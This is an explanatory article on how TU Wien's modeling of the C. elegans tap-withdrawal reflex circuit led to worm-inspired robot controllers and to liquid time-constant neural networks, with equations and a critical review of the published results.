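# From worm circuits to liquid neural networks: C. elegans modeling at TU Wien and the origin of Liquid AI's ideas

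## The worm's tap reflex and how it was modeled in Vienna

Liquid neural networks are artificial neural networks whose neurons react faster or slower depending on their input. Ramin Hasani and Mathias Lechner developed them from equations that describe the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans* (*C. elegans*), a soil worm about a millimetre long. The work began at TU Wien, the Vienna University of Technology, where Radu Grosu's group modeled the worm between 2015 and 2020. It led to the liquid time-constant (LTC) network, from which the company Liquid AI took its name and founding idea. In an LTC network, a neuron's time constant, the time scale on which its state settles after its input changes, varies with the input.

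Hasani was Grosu's doctoral student, with the MIT roboticist Daniela Rus as second adviser. Hasani's 2020 thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, traces LTC networks to models "originally developed to explain the nervous system of small species". In the acknowledgements, Hasani thanks Lechner for thousands of hours of joint research and writes that the dissertation would have been impossible without him.

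Computer scientists had practical reasons to pick this animal. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their wiring in 1986. Grosu and colleagues at Stony Brook University had worked on formal verification, a set of methods for proving that a system behaves correctly under every condition in some range. Chip designers rely on these methods, and the group had already applied them to heart cells, which are electrically excitable like neurons. In *Model Checking Tap Withdrawal in C. Elegans* (2015), Islam, DeFrancisco and colleagues, including Grosu, hoped to do for neuroscience what design automation had done for electronics. In the worm, they had a small circuit, a published set of equations for it, and experiments to check their answers against.

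### From touch to movement

When a tap shakes the dish a worm is crawling on, the worm usually backs up. Biologists call this the tap-withdrawal reflex. Some worms move forward faster instead, and a few do nothing.

In *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans* (1985), Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues had traced the wiring behind a related response, the worm's reaction to a light touch on the body. They reconstructed the connections from electron micrographs of thin slices, then killed chosen cells with a laser and watched how the animals behaved. The touch pathways contain six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons (cells between the receptors and the motor neurons) and 69 motor neurons. Signals from a touch at the front pass through the interneurons AVD and AVB, and those from a touch at the rear pass through PVC.

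A tap shakes the whole animal, so it excites the front and rear touch neurons together, and these push the worm in opposite directions. Wicks and Rankin (1995), in *Integration of mechanosensory stimuli in Caenorhabditis elegans*, repeated the laser experiments with taps. Their results mostly confirmed the roles that Chalfie and colleagues had proposed, with some changes to the cast. They could find no role for the LUA interneurons. Killing either DVA or the PVD neurons, which lie outside the touch circuit, made reversals rarer and smaller and also weakened accelerations. That leaves nine classes of neuron in the version of the circuit that the Vienna group first studied:

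| Neurons | Kind | Part in the reflex |
|---|---|---|
| ALM, AVM | Touch neurons, front | Favor backing up |
| PLM | Touch neurons, rear | Favor moving forward |
| PVD | Sensory neurons | Strengthen both responses |
| AVD | Interneurons | Relay front touch towards the backward command |
| PVC | Interneurons | Relay rear touch towards the forward command |
| DVA | Interneuron | Strengthens both responses |
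| AVA | Command neurons | Trigger backward movement |
| AVB | Command neurons | Trigger forward movement |

Signals run mostly in one direction, from sensory neurons through interneurons and command neurons to motor neurons, but the interneurons also feed back on one another. The group later reused this layout for robot control, and *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?* (2018) describes it as typical of the worm.

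### The 1996 equations

Wicks, Roehrig and Rankin turned the tap-withdrawal circuit into a system of differential equations in 1996. In the form that Islam and colleagues give, each class of neuron has a single voltage $V_i$, which changes according to

$$C_i\frac{dV_i}{dt}=\frac{V_{l,i}-V_i}{R_i}+\sum_j I^{gap}_{ij}+\sum_j I^{syn}_{ij}+I^{stim}_i$$

Here $C_i$ is the capacitance of the cell membrane, and every term on the right is an electric current.

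The first term is the leak current, which flows through the membrane resistance $R_i$ and pulls the neuron's voltage back toward its leak voltage $V_{l,i}$. If no other current flowed, the voltage would approach $V_{l,i}$ exponentially with a fixed time constant, $R_iC_i$.

The second term covers gap junctions, direct electrical connections that pass current both ways:

$$I^{gap}_{ij}=n^{gap}_{ij}\,g^{gap}\,(V_j-V_i)$$

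This is Ohm's law. The current grows with the number of junctions $n^{gap}_{ij}$, the conductance of each, and the voltage difference between the two cells.

Chemical synapses, in the third term, work in one direction only. The voltage of the sending neuron $j$ controls how far the synapse opens, and the open synapse then pulls the receiving neuron $i$ towards a reversal potential $E_j$:

$$I^{syn}_{ij}=n^{syn}_{ij}\,g^{syn}\,\sigma_j\,(E_j-V_i),\qquad \sigma_j=\frac{1}{1+9^{-2(V_j-U_j)/W}}$$

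A high reversal potential makes the synapse excitatory and a low one makes it inhibitory. The factor $\sigma_j$ sets the fraction of the maximum conductance $g^{syn}$ that is active. It is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from zero to one, and it climbs from 10% to 90% as the sending neuron's voltage crosses a band of width $W$ centred on $U_j$, that neuron's resting voltage in the circuit. Islam and colleagues write the same curve as an exponential with the constant 4.3944, which equals 2 ln 9. The modelers obtained the resting voltages by assuming that every synapse is half open at rest and solving the resulting linear equations.

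The synapse has no memory or delay, so its conductance depends only on the sending neuron's voltage at that instant. The conductance multiplies both $V_i$ and $E_j$, so an open synapse changes both the voltage at which the receiving neuron settles and how quickly it settles. The idea for the LTC network came from this property.

The last term, $I^{stim}$, is the tap itself, a current injected into the sensory neurons. To get from voltages to movement, the model skips the motor neurons and compares the two command neurons:

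$$\text{propensity to reverse}\;\propto\;\int (V_{AVA}-V_{AVB})\,dt$$

A large positive value means the worm backs up, a large negative value means it accelerates, and a value near zero means it does nothing. The integral runs from the start of the tap until the simulation ends or the difference changes sign. Sign changes in the first 100 milliseconds are not counted, so that brief transients do not determine the outcome.

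The wiring diagram gives the number of connections but does not show which synapses excite and which inhibit. Wicks, Roehrig and Rankin inferred these signs from behavior, by looking for the ones that made the simulated worm respond like a real one. They took the conductances and capacitances from a mix of measurements, estimates and rules of thumb. The model reproduces a normal reversal partly because the signs were chosen to make it do so, so its behavior after a neuron is removed is a better test.

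### What the Vienna and Stony Brook group proved

Each simulation of the 1996 model represents one worm with one set of parameter values, but real worms vary. Islam and colleagues wanted to know which ranges of values produce reversal, acceleration or no response. No finite number of simulations can settle this, because there are always untested values between the tested ones.

Reachability analysis can prove that a whole range of parameter values produces a reversal. The model is a system of nine equations, one for each class of neuron, and the researchers added the parameter being studied as an extra variable that stays constant over time. They then covered the range of starting points with small balls and simulated the trajectory from the centre of each. An algorithm by Chuchu Fan and Sayan Mitra, who co-wrote the paper, bounds how far neighboring trajectories can drift from the simulated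 one. Widening the simulated trajectory by that bound gives a tube that contains every trajectory starting in the ball. If AVA's voltage stays above AVB's throughout the tube for a chosen interval after the tap, then every parameter value in the ball produces a reversal. If the check fails, the algorithm splits the ball into smaller ones and repeats the check.

They first varied the gap-junction conductance of AVM, a front touch neuron, in an intact worm and kept everything else at the 1996 values. Their parameter was 10 divided by the conductance, normalized by the cell's capacitance, so a smaller value means a stronger junction.

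| Parameter | Normalized conductance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.214 | 1,000 down to about 47 | Reversal proved |
| 0.214 to 0.63 | about 47 down to 16 | Nothing proved |
| 0.63 to 1 | about 16 down to 10 | Acceleration proved |

The direction makes biological sense, since a strong connection from a front touch neuron should favor backing away. The middle range is harder to interpret, because the researchers required AVA to stay above AVB at every moment in the interval. This is stricter than the integral rule, so some values in the gap may well produce reversals that the method could not certify. They also report that no value of this conductance makes the intact worm ignore the tap. This is hard to reconcile with the gap, since the two command neurons presumably come close to balance somewhere between proved reversal and proved acceleration, and the model defines no response as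 near-balance. The researchers did find a tiny region of no response when they varied three conductances together.

Islam and colleagues then compared the sizes of these ranges with the behavior of real worms, 98% of which reversed in the 1995 experiments. How well they agree depends on the scale. Measured in conductance, the proved reversal range is about 953 units wide and the acceleration range about 6, which appears to match the experiments. Measured in the parameter that the researchers varied, the acceleration range is wider, 0.37 against 0.204. With two conductances, the scale matters even more. The proved regions for reversal and acceleration in the intact worm are squares of identical size in the parameter, 0.0005 on each side, but converting them to conductance makes the reversal region about 14 million times larger than the acceleration region. The proofs hold for the ranges they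 cover, but the match with population percentages means little unless one knows how conductances are distributed among worms.

The tests with missing neurons are more informative. With both ALM and AVM removed, the model accelerated over one range of PLM's conductance, did not respond over another, and never reversed, as expected of an animal without its front touch neurons. With only ALM removed, the model mostly reversed, whereas most real worms had accelerated. Ordinary simulations of the 1996 equations gave the same wrong result, and Wicks had already noticed the problem. The fault therefore lies in the model of the circuit, which verification could not repair.

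The 2016 follow-up by Islam, Wang and colleagues, *Probabilistic reachability analysis of the tap withdrawal circuit in caenorhabditis elegans*, was the first of these studies with Hasani as an author. It addressed the population question more directly by treating differences between worms as uncertainty about the parameters. The team encoded each response as a hybrid automaton, a model that combines continuous equations with discrete switches, and used a solver for such systems together with statistical tests to estimate how probable each response is. Their estimates were correct for four groups of worms with neurons removed, and they predicted the behavior of two groups that Wicks and colleagues had not considered. Matching frequencies in four groups is stronger evidence than comparing interval widths, though such estimates still depend on the assumed distribution of the parameters.

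### More detailed worms

The 1996 model treats a neuron as a leaky capacitor. Hasani's next project put the ion channels back in. Hasani, Beneder and colleagues (2017), in *SIM-CE*, built a simulator in Simulink, a graphical modeling tool for engineers, in which each neuron follows

$$C_m\frac{dV}{dt}=-(I_{Ca}+I_K+I_{sK}+I_{Leak})+\sum(I_{syn}+I_{gap}+I_{stim})$$

The new terms are a calcium current, a voltage-controlled potassium current and a second potassium current that calcium inside the cell switches on. Further equations track the calcium concentration as channels let calcium in, proteins bind it and a pump removes it. These equations help in comparing the model with experiments, because biologists often observe worm neurons through fluorescent calcium signals. The synapses kept the sigmoid form of the 1996 model, with a reversal potential of 0 millivolts for excitation and −90 for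 inhibition.

To test the simulator on the tap-withdrawal circuit, Hasani and colleagues stimulated AVM. The backward command neuron AVA became active and the forward command neuron AVB became inactive, as expected after a touch at the front. This was a single qualitative check, and the paper reports no measure of fit and no trials with neurons removed. The eight cells it lists oddly include LUA, for which Wicks and Rankin had found no role, and omit DVA and PVD, which had proved to matter. The parameters were also loosely constrained, with the simulator's table allowing a tenfold range for the conductance of both synapses and gap junctions and a fifteenfold range for the main potassium channel.

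A worm that is tapped repeatedly responds less and less, an effect called habituation. In a companion paper, *Non-Associative Learning Representation in the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, Hasani, Fuchs and colleagues (2017) reproduced this effect in a model of a single touch neuron by making its maximum potassium conductance depend on the strength and timing of past taps. Potassium currents return an excited neuron to rest, so raising that conductance damps the response. The simulated calcium signal shrank over repeated pulses, as it had in published recordings from a real neuron. The group obtained a similar decline further along the circuit by letting synapses change how much transmitter they release and the state of their receptors.

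The researchers compared the model with the recordings by eye, without giving an error figure, and they chose the dependence on past taps so that the response would decline. They showed that a changing potassium conductance is enough to produce habituation, but not that the worm habituates this way. The paper presents a neuron whose internal parameters shift with its input as inspiration for new learning algorithms, which shows what the group was looking for. The mechanism differs from the one in LTC networks, where the time constant changes from moment to moment because synapses open and close.

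The group also worked on crawling. In the TU Wien thesis *Towards distributed controllers based on caenorhabditis*, Balún (2016) studied the worm's locomotion circuit to understand how neurons control movement, and thanked Grosu and Hasani for their help. David Lung, another member of the group, worked on a forward-crawling network with OpenWorm, an open-science project that aims to simulate the whole animal. The network was a case study for c302, OpenWorm's software for generating models of the worm's nervous system from its wiring data. In *c302*, Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018), including Grosu and Hasani, connected the two AVB command neurons to 18 motor neurons that excite muscle, 19 that inhibit it, and 96 muscle cells. They aimed to produce a pattern of muscle activity that could drive a simulated body forwards.

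The guesses are unusually easy to see here. Nobody had measured the strengths of the synapses, so Gleeson and colleagues gave every connection the same weight, even where the map shows several contacts between two cells. They also overrode some of the mapped connections. The software's documentation, OpenWorm's *The c302 modelling framework for C. elegans*, labels basic electrical parameters, including a neuron's leak conductance, "BlindGuess". In one worked example, raising that conductance fourfold stops the simulated neuron from spiking. OpenWorm also warns that some configurations do not produce physiologically realistic results. A crawling pattern from such a network shows that the wiring can support crawling with some choice of parameter values, but not that the worm crawls this way.

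### Do worm neurons spike, and does wiring predict signals?

All the tap-circuit models assume that worm neurons communicate through smoothly varying voltages. Most animals' neurons instead send spikes, brief all-or-none pulses that depend on sodium channels. Hasani and colleagues point out that *C. elegans* lacks voltage-gated sodium channels and so cannot produce sodium spikes. This was the standard view, and Kunert, Shlizerman and Kutz (2013), in *Investigating dynamical properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome through full-network simulations*, noted that genetic and electrical studies had consistently failed to find them.

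Some worm neurons do spike, contrary to the broader claim that none do. Liu and colleagues reported in 2018 that the AWA neurons, which detect odors, fire all-or-none action potentials, and OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* now includes this result among the data for its models. Calcium carries these spikes, so they do not contradict the statement about sodium. The AWA neurons are also not part of the tap-withdrawal circuit, so smooth voltages remain a reasonable approximation for the tap reflex, though not necessarily for the whole nervous system.

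The assumption about wiring is more doubtful, because biologists had long known that a map of synapses does not fully show what a circuit does. Jorgensen and Rankin, in *Neural Plasticity*, distinguish anatomical connectivity, the physical arrangement of synapses, from functional connectivity, the effects that cells actually have on one another. A synapse may have no effect. In the sea slug *Tritonia*, the same interneurons inhibit one another while the animal withdraws from a threat but excite one another when it swims away.

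In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded the responses of others across the head. The signals did not follow the paths that models built from anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also release molecules that act on cells they share no synapse with, and a wiring diagram omits those routes.

Newer models do better by giving up some of the isolation that makes the tap circuit convenient to model. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, treats the neurons that control forward and backward movement as a small core driven by many other cells. Its model reproduces the switching between directions far more realistically than earlier dynamical models, but matches measured maps of functional connectivity less well for subtle responses. The results also suggest that backward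 movement may act as a brake on forward movement rather than simply being its opposite. If so, the 1996 rule of subtracting AVB's voltage from AVA's is too simple, even where it gives the correct answer.

Wicks, Roehrig and Rankin had to infer the signs of the synapses from behavior, and these signs are still partly unknown. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a simulation study from September 2026, finds that gap junctions dominate network synchronization, which fits Islam and colleagues' earlier decision to vary those connections first. But it lists uncertainty about synaptic sign as a limitation and describes the match between the worm's "behavioral circuits" and its biology as only approximate.

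## Turning the reflex circuit into a robot controller

The tap-withdrawal circuit switches a worm between backward and forward movement. A controller that balances a pole on a cart similarly pushes the cart one way or the other, depending on how the pole tilts. Because of this similarity, Lechner, Grosu and Hasani (2017), in *Worm-level Control through Search-based Reinforcement Learning*, used the circuit as a controller. They kept its wiring and changed only the parameters in its equations.

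### Balancing a pole

The task came from Roboschool, a set of simulated robots for testing learning methods. At each step the simulator supplies the pole's angle and angular velocity and the cart's position and velocity. The circuit has four classes of touch neuron, and each signal needs two, one for positive values and one for negative, so the circuit can take only two of the four signals. The team chose the pole's angle and angular velocity.

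| Signal | Neuron for positive values | Neuron for negative values |
|---|---|---|
| Pole angle (input) | PLM | AVM |
| Pole angular velocity (input) | ALM | PVD |
| Force on the cart (output) | FWD | REV |

FWD and REV stand for the forward and backward motor neurons.

A touch neuron's voltage runs from −70 mV at rest to −20 mV when fully active. If the neuron carries the positive values of a signal $x$, its voltage is

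$$V(x)=-70+50\,\frac{x}{x_{max}}\ \text{mV}\qquad (0\le x\le x_{max})$$

The potential stays at −70 mV for negative $x$ and at −20 mV above $x_{max}$, and a tilt of half the maximum gives −45 mV. The outputs use the same scale to convert potentials into forces. FWD produces no force at −70 mV and full forward force at −20 mV, REV does the same in the opposite direction, and the two forces add up.

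This arrangement only partly matches the worm's reflex. The angle inputs follow it, with a rear touch neuron for one side and a front touch neuron for the other, but the angular velocity inputs do not. When the pole is falling towards the positive side, PLM and ALM are active together, although in the worm they favor opposite movements. Training had to compensate for this mismatch.

The wiring, the type of each synapse and the reversal potentials (the same as in SIM-CE) stayed fixed. The free parameters were each neuron's capacitance, leak conductance and leak voltage, the strength of each connection, and the steepness of each chemical synapse's sigmoid. The voltages are realistic, but the capacitances ranged from a thousandth of a farad to one farad, far larger than any cell's. Their size doesn't matter, because only the ratios of capacitance to conductance affect the behavior. With all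 synapses closed, the permitted ranges give time constants from 0.2 milliseconds to 20 seconds.

Lechner and colleagues found the parameters by random search, which needs no gradients:

1. Add random noise to the current parameters.
2. Run the simulation $N$ times with the new values and compute a score from the total rewards.
3. Keep the new values if they score better than the current ones, and otherwise discard them.
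4. After a set number of comparisons, score the current values again, so that one lucky result cannot block later improvements.

The score is the average of the $k$ worst runs. With the returns (total rewards) sorted from lowest to highest, it is

$$f(\theta)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_{(i)}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the free parameters. A pole that happens to start almost upright earns a high return without any skill, and averaging the worst runs removes such cases.

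After 12 hours of search, the circuit reached the maximum return of 1,000. A standard engineering controller and an ordinary neural network also reach 1,000, so the result shows that the circuit can do the task, but not which of the three is best. The circuit received no information about the cart's position, and the reward did not depend on it, so the cart drifted slowly without lowering the return and would have hit the end of its track if the evaluation had continued.

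In February 2018, Neuroscience News ran TU Wien's press release under the title *Worm Uploaded to a Computer and Trained to Balance a Pole*. In it, Grosu said that "no human being has written even one line of code for this controller". That is fair for the synaptic strengths, but the team did choose which neuron received which signal. The "uploaded worm" was also just one reflex circuit of 11 model neurons, not the whole nervous system.

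### More tasks and a rover that parks itself

In *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018), Lechner, Hasani and Grosu removed the drift by giving the circuit the cart's position instead of the pole's angular velocity. They also added a bonus of up to 20% for staying near the centre, which raised the maximum return to 1,200. They called the retrained circuits neuronal circuit policies, which are easily confused with the neural circuit policy, a different network the group built for driving in 2020.

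The 2018 paper covers five tasks: the pendulum, a similar cart-pole task from another toolkit, parking, and two versions of the "mountain car", in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The team ran 12 independent searches for each task. All 12 succeeded on the pendulum and on parking, but only five succeeded on each of the cart-pole and one version of the mountain car, and three on the other version. The paper's scores are averages over the successful searches only.

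Lechner and colleagues also tested the worst-runs score, which averages only the worst of 20 runs. It helped slightly on the pendulum, where reward accumulates gradually, but hurt on the version of the mountain car that gives a reward only when the car reaches its goal. Early in training on that task, a few lucky successes are the only sign of progress, and the worst-runs score discards them.

For the parking task, the team trained the circuit in a simulator and then installed it on a real Pioneer rover. PVD and PLM received the rover's coordinates, ALM its heading and AVM a start signal. The command neuron AVA drove right turns and AVB left turns, and both also drove forward motion. The route was a fixed sequence (forward, left, forward, right, forward, stop) with checkpoints. At each checkpoint's deadline, the circuit lost reward in proportion to the rover's distance from the checkpoint.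 The paper describes the result on the real robot as "a reasonable parking performance" and links to a video, but doesn't give a position error or the number of trials. The result demonstrates that the parameters carry over from simulation to hardware on one route.

*Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 inputs and six outputs. An added layer compressed the 17 inputs into two signals for the touch neurons, and another expanded the two motor neurons' voltages into six commands. The paper also made the search adaptive, so random changes grow after a success and shrink after a failure. *A Natural Lottery Ticket Winner* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2020) is the final version, and it renamed the controllers "ordinary neural circuits".

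Both papers compare the worm's circuit with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain feedforward network, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard recurrent one. Both networks had as many cells as the worm's circuit and were trained with the same random search. The table gives average scores, with success rates over ten runs in brackets. Two more rows show MLPs trained with PPO and A2C, policy-gradient methods that estimate how each weight affects the reward.

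| Controller | Pendulum | Mountain car | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm circuit | 1,168.5 (90%) | 91.5 (80%) | 2,587.4 (72.7%) |
| Random circuits | 138.1 (10%) | 54.0 (50%) | 1,743.0 (50%) |
| MLP | 1,177.5 (100%) | 95.9 (100%) | 1,271.8 (0%) |
| LSTM | 629.0 (40%) | 97.5 (100%) | 1,588.9 (10%) |
| MLP with PPO | 1,187.4 | 94.6 | not given |
| MLP with A2C | 1,191.2 | 86.4 | not given |

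On the two simple tasks, the plain MLP matched or slightly beat the worm's circuit and was more reliable. The circuit won clearly on Half-Cheetah, but the papers give no policy-gradient scores for that task. The results are therefore evidence that the circuit suits random search on Half-Cheetah, but not that it beats a network trained in the usual way.

The circuit was also not much smaller than the MLP, its closest rival. It has 28 synapses, and Hasani and colleagues describe it as 77% sparser than a fully connected network, but each neuron and synapse has several parameters. On Half-Cheetah, the worm's circuit had 102 trainable parameters, the MLP 104 and the LSTM 169.

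### Did the worm's wiring help?

The 2020 paper's title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the finding that a large, randomly initialized network contains small subnetworks, called winning tickets, that can match its performance when trained alone. Hasani and colleagues proposed that the tap-withdrawal circuit is a winning ticket that evolution had already found. They supported this with a measurement on the wiring diagram and with the random circuits in the table above.

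The measurement is maximum flow. Treat every connection as a pipe with a limited capacity, and require that as much flows out of each intermediate neuron as flows in. The maximum flow is the most that can then pass from a sensory neuron to a motor neuron. The team generated 40,000 random networks under four increasingly strict sets of rules and divided the worm circuit's average flow by theirs:

| Rules for the random networks | Ratio for FWD | Ratio for REV |
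|---|---|---|
| Sensory neurons connect only to interneurons | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| Sensory neurons may also connect to command neurons | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| As above, with no duplicate connections | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| As above, with no self-connections | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The worm's wiring carries more flow than loosely constrained random networks. But most of the advantage disappears when the random networks have no duplicate connections, and a random network that follows all the rules comes within 1% of the worm's flow. This suggests that the advantage comes from the layered layout rather than the worm's particular connections. Maximum flow also leaves out inhibition and timing, and neurons do not conserve a signal as pipes conserve water. Hasani and colleagues concede that graph theory alone misses the dynamics, and they do not show that higher flow leads to better control.

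The trained random circuits are better evidence, because they used the same neuron model and search as the worm's circuit and were the same size (11 neurons and 28 synapses). If those three things explained the worm circuit's results, the random circuits should have done about as well, but they did much worse. On the pendulum, only one in ten succeeded.

The reported sizes of the gaps are less reliable. In a separate table that includes failed runs, the worm circuit's pendulum score is 866.4, not 1,168.5. The two figures cannot come from the same ten runs, because nine successes averaging 1,168.5 would alone put the mean above 1,050. The worm circuit's mountain-car score of 91.5 matches the 2018 figure, which left out failed runs, while the random circuits' scores include them. The pendulum difference is still large at 866.4 against 138.1.

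It is unclear which feature of the wiring made the difference. The random circuits had random connections and synapse types, restricted only by the rule that no synapse may lead into a sensory neuron, so some may have had no useful path from sensors to motors. The layered random networks from the flow test would have been a fairer comparison, because they match the worm's general layout but not its exact connections. The team had already built these networks, but the paper doesn't report their scores on the control tasks.

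On Half-Cheetah, even the random circuits scored higher on average than the MLP and the LSTM, though the scores varied widely. This suggests that part of the circuit's advantage there comes from the neuron model or the sparsity, and that the wiring adds to it.

An outside group later ran something close to the missing control, using the worm's locomotion circuit instead of the tap-withdrawal circuit. In *Biological connectomes as a representation for the architecture of artificial neural networks*, Schmidgall, Schuman and Parsa (2022) trained the locomotion circuit to drive a simulated six-link swimmer, which moves much like a worm. The exact wiring did best. A network that kept only the numbers of neurons and synapses and the ratio of excitation to inhibition retained part of the benefit. Realistic spiking neurons started with a score of about 130, against 50 for simple artificial neurons,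 but the final scores were similar. On image classification, the worm's wiring did far worse than denser general-purpose networks.

Worm wiring can therefore help when a task resembles what the circuit does in the animal, but there is no reason to expect the same benefit on unrelated tasks. Balancing a pole is plausibly similar enough, because it requires choosing between two opposite movements.

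### Building new circuits from small patterns

The tap-withdrawal circuit has only four sensory inputs, which limits the robots it can control. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues designed new circuits instead of copying it, using the same neuron and synapse equations. The new circuits keep the worm's layered layout and join neurons by six two-neuron patterns called design operators. The 2019 paper, *Designing Worm-inspired Neural Networks for Interpretable Robotic Control*, appeared at ICRA, a major robotics conference, and its co-authors included Manuel Zimmer, a neurobiologist who records activity in the worm's brain.

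| Operator | Effect on the two neurons | Use in a controller |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation | One activates the other | Lets a trigger condition start an action |
| Inhibition | One suppresses the other | Blocks motor neurons that oppose an action |
| Coupling | Their voltages move together | Passes on sensor signals |
| Sequencing | They activate in order | Puts actions in order |
| Conservation | They keep each other active | Runs actions in parallel |
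| Selection | They compete to be active | Separates actions that exclude each other |

Conservation shows how such a pattern can provide memory. In the simplest case, a neuron excites itself:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt}=G\,(V_{leak}-V)+w\,\sigma(V)\,(E-V)$$

Suppose $V_{leak}$ is −70 mV, $E$ is 0 mV, $G$ is 1, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ has its midpoint at −40 mV and a steepness of 0.5 per millivolt. At −70 mV the synapse is closed and the neuron stays at rest. A strong synapse, with $w=2.5$, creates a second stable voltage at −70/(1 + 2.5) = −20 mV, where the leak and synaptic currents balance and the synapse stays fully open. An unstable balance point lies between the two stable voltages, at about −42 mV. A brief input that pushes the neuron past this point sends it up to −20 mV, where it remains after the input ends.

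A weak synapse, $w=0.5$, could hold the neuron only at about −47 mV, even when fully open. The synapse is nearly closed at that voltage, so the neuron falls back to rest and the memory is lost. Lechner and colleagues found the same change from three balance points to one in both a single neuron and a pair.

To build a controller, a designer lists the actions a task requires, gives each a command neuron, and joins the neurons with operators that match the order of the actions. For parking, one circuit drove the rover until a laser scanner detected a free space, a second carried out six movements in sequence, and a third used sonar to prevent rear collisions. The second circuit had 39 neurons and 49 trainable parameters. A random search over a population of candidates adjusted the parameters to make the rover follow a reference path.

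Lechner and colleagues point out that the smallest standard recurrent network in their comparison needed 943 parameters, 19 times as many as the worm-inspired circuit. But they had trained the standard networks to reproduce that circuit's output, so the circuit was correct by definition, and the test measures how well other networks imitate it, not which network parks best. The designer had also put the order of the movements into the circuit's wiring, so the search had much less to find.

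The team built a similar network for a robot arm with seven joints and a gripper, using five command neurons for reaching, gripping, carrying, releasing and returning. They trained its parts separately and then tuned the whole network. The arm moved an object in simulation, but the paper gives no error or success rate.

In the noise tests, the parking circuit still followed a decent path, with some delay, when the noise was as strong as the output signal. Its output also varied less than that of the standard networks as the noise increased. The team tentatively suggests that the neurons' capacitance smooths out rapid fluctuations. If so, the robustness comes from the neuron model, and a simple filter on the inputs might partly protect other networks too.

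### How the group measured interpretability

In 2018 Lechner and colleagues plotted the activity of the neurons in the retrained reflex circuit to find out what each one did, which the designer already knows in a circuit built from design operators. On the pendulum, AVM, AVD, AVA and REV kept the pole from falling to one side, and PLM, PVC, AVB and FWD kept it from falling to the other. This resembles the competition in the worm. On the mountain car the roles changed, with AVD helping to drive FWD, so a neuron's role in the worm does not reliably predict its role in the controller.

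The later papers add a numerical measure based on a plot of one neuron's activity against a motor neuron's. The slope between each pair of consecutive time points is converted to an angle. Mostly positive angles mean that the two neurons' activities rise and fall together, and mostly negative angles mean that one rises as the other falls. For the rover's right-turn neuron, Hasani and colleagues classed AVM, AVD and AVA as positive contributors, PVD, PLM and PVC as antagonists, and DVA and AVB as switching between the two roles.

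The printed definition cannot produce that result. Under it, a contribution is positive if there are more than half as many positive angles as negative ones, and negative if the reverse is true. A 60–40 split meets both conditions, and any neuron with nonzero slopes meets at least one, so the switching category is always empty. The team must have used a different threshold.

A more basic limitation is that the measure detects only correlation. Hasani writes in his thesis that interpretability has no formal mathematical definition, and he treats a model as more interpretable when people can better understand its internal dynamics and decisions. One criterion he lists is causality, meaning how changes to a network's parts alter its decisions. The measure does not test this, because it compares activity traces without changing the network. Deleting neurons one at a time, as biologists had done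 in the worm with a laser, would test it directly. The measure would also work on other recurrent networks, so it does not show that the worm's circuit is easier to understand than an LSTM.

Hasani and colleagues also tracked how each neuron's time constant changed while the rover parked. The time constants of PVC and AVA varied most, which the team linked to these neurons' role in switching between phases of the maneuver.

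## From the membrane equation to the liquid time-constant network

The time constants in the rover's circuit changed as a side effect of how its synapses work. In *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (2018), Hasani, Lechner and colleagues made this property the defining feature of a class of networks. The paper is short and contains no experiments, but Chapter 3 of Hasani's thesis repeats the derivation and adds a training method and tests.

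The liquid state machine, which Wolfgang Maass and colleagues introduced in 2002, is a different kind of network despite the similar name. It is a large, randomly connected network of spiking neurons whose connections stay fixed while a simple readout learns from their activity. The word "liquid" in its name comes from a comparison of that activity to ripples in water. LTC neurons do not spike, and training adjusts the connections between them.

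### Where the variable time constant comes from

Take a neuron with a leak current and one chemical synapse:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt}=G\,(V_{leak}-V)+w\,\sigma\,(E-V)$$

Here $G$ is the leak conductance, $w$ the synapse's maximum conductance, $E$ its reversal potential and $\sigma$ the fraction of it that is open. Dividing by $C$, writing $\tau=C/G$ and collecting the terms that multiply $V$ gives

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-\left(\frac{1}{\tau}+\frac{w}{C}\sigma\right)V+\left(\frac{V_{leak}}{\tau}+\frac{w}{C}\sigma E\right)$$

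If $\sigma$ stays constant, $V$ approaches a resting state exponentially. The first bracket is the rate of approach, so its reciprocal is the time constant. The resting state is the second bracket divided by the first:

$$\tau_{sys}=\frac{1}{1/\tau+(w/C)\,\sigma},\qquad V_\infty=\tau_{sys}\left(\frac{V_{leak}}{\tau}+\frac{w}{C}\sigma E\right)$$

Suppose that $\tau=1$, $w/C=9$, $V_{leak}=0$ and $E=1$.

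| Synapse opening σ | Time constant | Resting state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

When a signal arrives and fully opens the synapse, the neuron's state moves 63% of the way to 0.9 in 0.1 time units. When the signal ends and the synapse closes, the state takes ten times as long to fall back by the same proportion.

A neuron in a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CT-RNN) usually has a fixed time constant. With the same numbers, its equation is

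$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x+9\sigma$$

The CT-RNN neuron's time constant is always 1, and its resting states for the three values of $\sigma$ are 0, 4.5 and 9. If both neurons start at zero and $\sigma$ jumps to 1, they start rising at the same speed. The LTC neuron soon levels off, because the synaptic current shrinks as $V$ approaches $E$, while the CT-RNN neuron keeps climbing towards 9. The LTC neuron "reacts faster" in the sense that it settles sooner.

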